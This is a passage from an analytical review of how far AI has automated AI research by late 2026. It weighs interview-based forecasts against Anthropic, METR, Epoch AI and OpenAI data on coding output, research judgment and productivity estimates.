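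Participants offered explanations for the divide. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation. A former frontier-company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress proved wrong. Some pointed out that researchers who expect rapid progress tend to leave universities for frontier companies, and skeptics noted that those companies need to impress investors.

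If company researchers and academics have different expectations, a survey's average depends on how many of each respond, and the 2023 survey had relatively few respondents from industry. The interviews don't settle which group is right, but a modeler can run the model once with each group's assumptions and compare the results.

The interviews also suggest a change to how models of AI progress divide compute. Ten participants thought limited compute would lead companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, because chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. The AI Futures Model divides compute among training, experiments and automated coders in fixed proportions. If these participants are right, a company would move more chips to research as its AI got better at doing research, and progress could be faster than fixed proportions imply.

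Field and colleagues' counts need some caution. In their abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. In their chart on whether companies would release such systems, only half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected them to stay internal. The two categories may differ, but the count clearly depends on how the category is defined. One author developed the themes alone, and the AI system Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

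The sample may also lean toward people who take the subject seriously. Epoch found some participants by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion", and 157 of the people it invited didn't take part. But Epoch also deliberately looked for dissenting views.

### A task list for measuring automation

Even with a good model of the research process, forecasters need measurements of how far automation has gone. Epoch AI published its list of more than sixty research tasks in June 2026 because forecasters were extending trends in things that are easy to measure. Some project growth in computing power but then have to guess how much an automated researcher would need. Others project the length of tasks that AI can complete, using tests that leave out much of a researcher's job. For example, training a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects in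 a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

Existing job descriptions are too broad to fill the gap. The US occupational database O\*NET lists 15 tasks for computer research scientists, starting with analyzing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list has six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things covers monitoring experiments, maintaining large computing clusters and keeping finished AI systems available to users.

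The list could help people interpret a rising test score by showing which parts of the job the test covers. They could also use it to track new trends, such as the share of tasks that AI has automated or how much it helps with each one. Owen asked participants for similar information, but about their own work, so the answers are hard to compare. With a common list, an interviewer could ask a company researcher and an academic about the same task and find out whether they disagree about AI's ability or have different jobs.

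For now, the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments of how far current AI automates each task, and its researchers acknowledge that these judgments are quite subjective. A 2 means that AI assists a person who does most of the work, a 3 that it does large chunks under close direction, and a 4 that it completes most of the task while a person supervises. Two raters could easily disagree about whether a person is closely directing the AI or supervising it. Averaging the ratings would also treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although only the latter leaves little or no work for a person.

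Even objective ratings wouldn't show how much faster research had become. If AI automated 54 of 60 tasks, the remaining six might still take half of researchers' time, and by the simple formula the work would go at most twice as fast. The list of tasks could also become outdated. Epoch AI's researchers note that AI systems might not need to write summary memos for one another and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

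## How do the predictions look in late 2026?

Owen's participants made predictions about the five years to 2029, and by December 2026 not quite half of that time had passed. Some predictions that AI wouldn't do something have already failed, while predictions that it would may still come true. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its AI system, Claude, is useful.

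### Engineering

Six of the eight participants doubted that AI would soon pass tests like Owen's two samples. The other two expected researchers to describe an experiment in ordinary language and leave the coding and running to an agent. Work at Anthropic now looks much more like what those two described. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of almost no change.

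Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its employees disagree about the code's quality. Many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Outside the company, METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that open-source maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automated tests.

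Reliability, which four participants named as an obstacle, has improved quickly. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the exact figure may be off. Someone also still has to check the work to find the roughly one in four sessions that fail.

Some of Anthropic's results are for tasks similar to Owen's two sample tests. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is performance engineering,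 and Owen had rated the prospects for automating it as unclear. But this task especially favors AI because the goal is fixed and a computer can check every attempt.

AI has also become very good at a more routine part of running experiments. The benchmark CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and nearly 100% fifteen months later. Owen's sparse-attention test is harder because the agent has to change the model first.

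In one debugging example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude succeeds. A crash is also an obvious failure, whereas P8 most wanted help with code that runs normally but gives wrong results.

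P8's other concern, that researchers need to write their own code to understand it, also has some support. An Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Judgment and new ideas

In April 2026, Anthropic described the gains as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted by Kwa), which fits the order of automation that the participants predicted. Later tests of research judgment have had mixed results, depending on the kind of judgment they measure.

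Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 where a researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

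However, Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher had gone off course. A model with the same judgment as the researcher would probably win more than half of such comparisons, because it would not always repeat the mistake. So 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement from 51% is more informative, since all the models faced the same moments. But with 129 cases, the margin of error on each score is about eight percentage points.

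In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made a fairer comparison with people. They recruited 24 experts for eight open-ended AI research tasks, with at least two experts on each. The person or model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent always wrote and ran the code, which separated judgment from coding ability. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

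Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much experiment compute a model needed to match the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt, so it could reach the same score with about 43% of the compute. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. Since December 2025 this kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The best scores the models can reach have kept improving at about the old pace.

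This goes against Owen's verdict that analyzing results would be hard to automate, at least for problems that a person has already chosen. TasteVal doesn't test the separate skill of choosing a problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most models were not clearly better than chance. The researchers' preferences may be wrong, but Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which the raters were confident and gave the two proposals very different scores.

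METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations for AI. Its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A likely reason for the gap between judgment and coding, according to the article, is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

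Anthropic has tried having AI agents run a research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. P6 had said that AI lacked the novelty to come up with, for example, methods that work only at very large scale.

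P1's doubts about models that learn by predicting text applied to mathematics and top-level software engineering as well as research. P1 may still be right that predicting text isn't enough by itself, since, according to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and coding. But P1 also doubted that anyone was putting much effort into the missing abilities, and that doubt now looks mistaken.

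### How much faster is research going?

P1 had called a 20 to 50% improvement from AI assistance "pretty optimistic". Kwa estimated the improvement at Anthropic from its figure of eight times as much code. Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents made each researcher about 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up the rest of their work. In the simplest version of the calculation, producing eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This result changes little with how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so they must code more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they would code 23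 times as fast, spend 17% of their time on it, and be 2.75 times as productive. With an elasticity of 3, they would code 4.2 times as fast, spend 95% of their time on it, and be 3.1 times as productive.

Other assumptions matter more.

| Assumption | Estimated gain per researcher |
|---|---|
| All code is equally valuable and AI speeds it all up equally | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
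| As above, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| All code is equal, and AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 times |

The figure of 1.83 comes from an experiment with only ten developers and is very uncertain. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that helps research most. The estimate is too high if they instead write extra code because it has become fun, or build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand.

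Under Greenblatt's rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. This could explain why Anthropic said in April that AI was still "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

By autumn the estimates were higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. It estimated that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the estimate is for well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to the kinds of judgment on which AI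 is weakest.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate surprised some well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Three of Owen's participants and most of Forethought's had expected compute to be a bottleneck.

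Doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling researchers' speed, according to a personal analysis by Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better AI comes partly from more training compute, which AI researchers don't provide, so their algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. As the easy improvements run out, keeping up the faster pace takes even more, perhaps 10 times. Anthropic employees informally report about 12 times.

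Cotra's figure is much higher than Kwa's, but they describe different periods and things. Kwa used code from the spring and assumed no help with other work. Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate of overall progress in the autumn, when employees had better models. If that estimate is too high, Cotra's figure for researchers is too high by a larger factor.

Data from OpenAI show an even sharper acceleration, but it is less clear that AI caused it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026)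 calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a model and its training, would have suggested a slowdown.

AI-assisted research could be one cause. A user of the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), offers another and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If the company fixed its problems and then used the improvements and computing power it had accumulated, loss would drop suddenly even with people doing all the work. The user doesn't claim to know that this happened, but says it should be ruled out first.

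Faster pretraining gains also don't necessarily make AI capabilities improve faster. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no such break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The OpenAI data therefore add little evidence that AI is speeding up research, and METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence despite the redactions.

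### Can people judge their own speed-up?

Owen asked people to estimate how much time AI would save them. METR has since found that people can misjudge this badly even after they have used AI for a task. In a trial in early 2025, it randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

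AI improved a great deal after that, and METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new developers in 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. Some developers left tasks off their lists, and some refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

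The remaining data had problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the missing people and tasks probably make the trial underestimate AI's benefit.

Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on self-reports, which the first trial had called into question. The technical workers in METR's 2026 survey, who reported much bigger gains in speed than in value, estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups had different jobs, so both results could be right.

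METR examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity rather than the workers themselves. A manager sees what a whole team produces and may be less influenced by how fast the work felt.

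In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview made them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. The poll result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement a month later that AI was well short of doubling its progress, because under Greenblatt's rule, employees who were really four times as productive would have made progress about 2.1 times as fast.

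An earlier Anthropic survey was even weaker. The company used it to argue that there was little risk of AI automating its research, but METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Which of Owen's findings hold up?

The time percentages are the weakest part of Owen's findings. To estimate that an agent would automate 60% of their time, P4 had to imagine a tool that didn't exist, which is probably harder than judging one you use every day. Even describing how you spend your time now is difficult. The most common fault in answers to METR's survey was dividing working time into shares that added up to far more than 100%. P3's estimate that debugging takes 70% of coding time may have a similar problem.

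Accurate percentages would also have missed work that people didn't spend time on before AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done such work.

Researchers still use the descriptions of research tasks, which don't depend on such estimates. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) roughly follow Owen's account of the research loop to explain what AI might automate. They also recommend software that tracks how researchers spend their time, much as Owen had suggested recording their screens.

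The predicted order of automation has also held up. Agents now do most of the coding at Anthropic, while people still choose the research problems. But Owen's participants generally expected less from AI in designing experiments and interpreting results, and a model has already outperformed the experts at both on TasteVal's eight problems.
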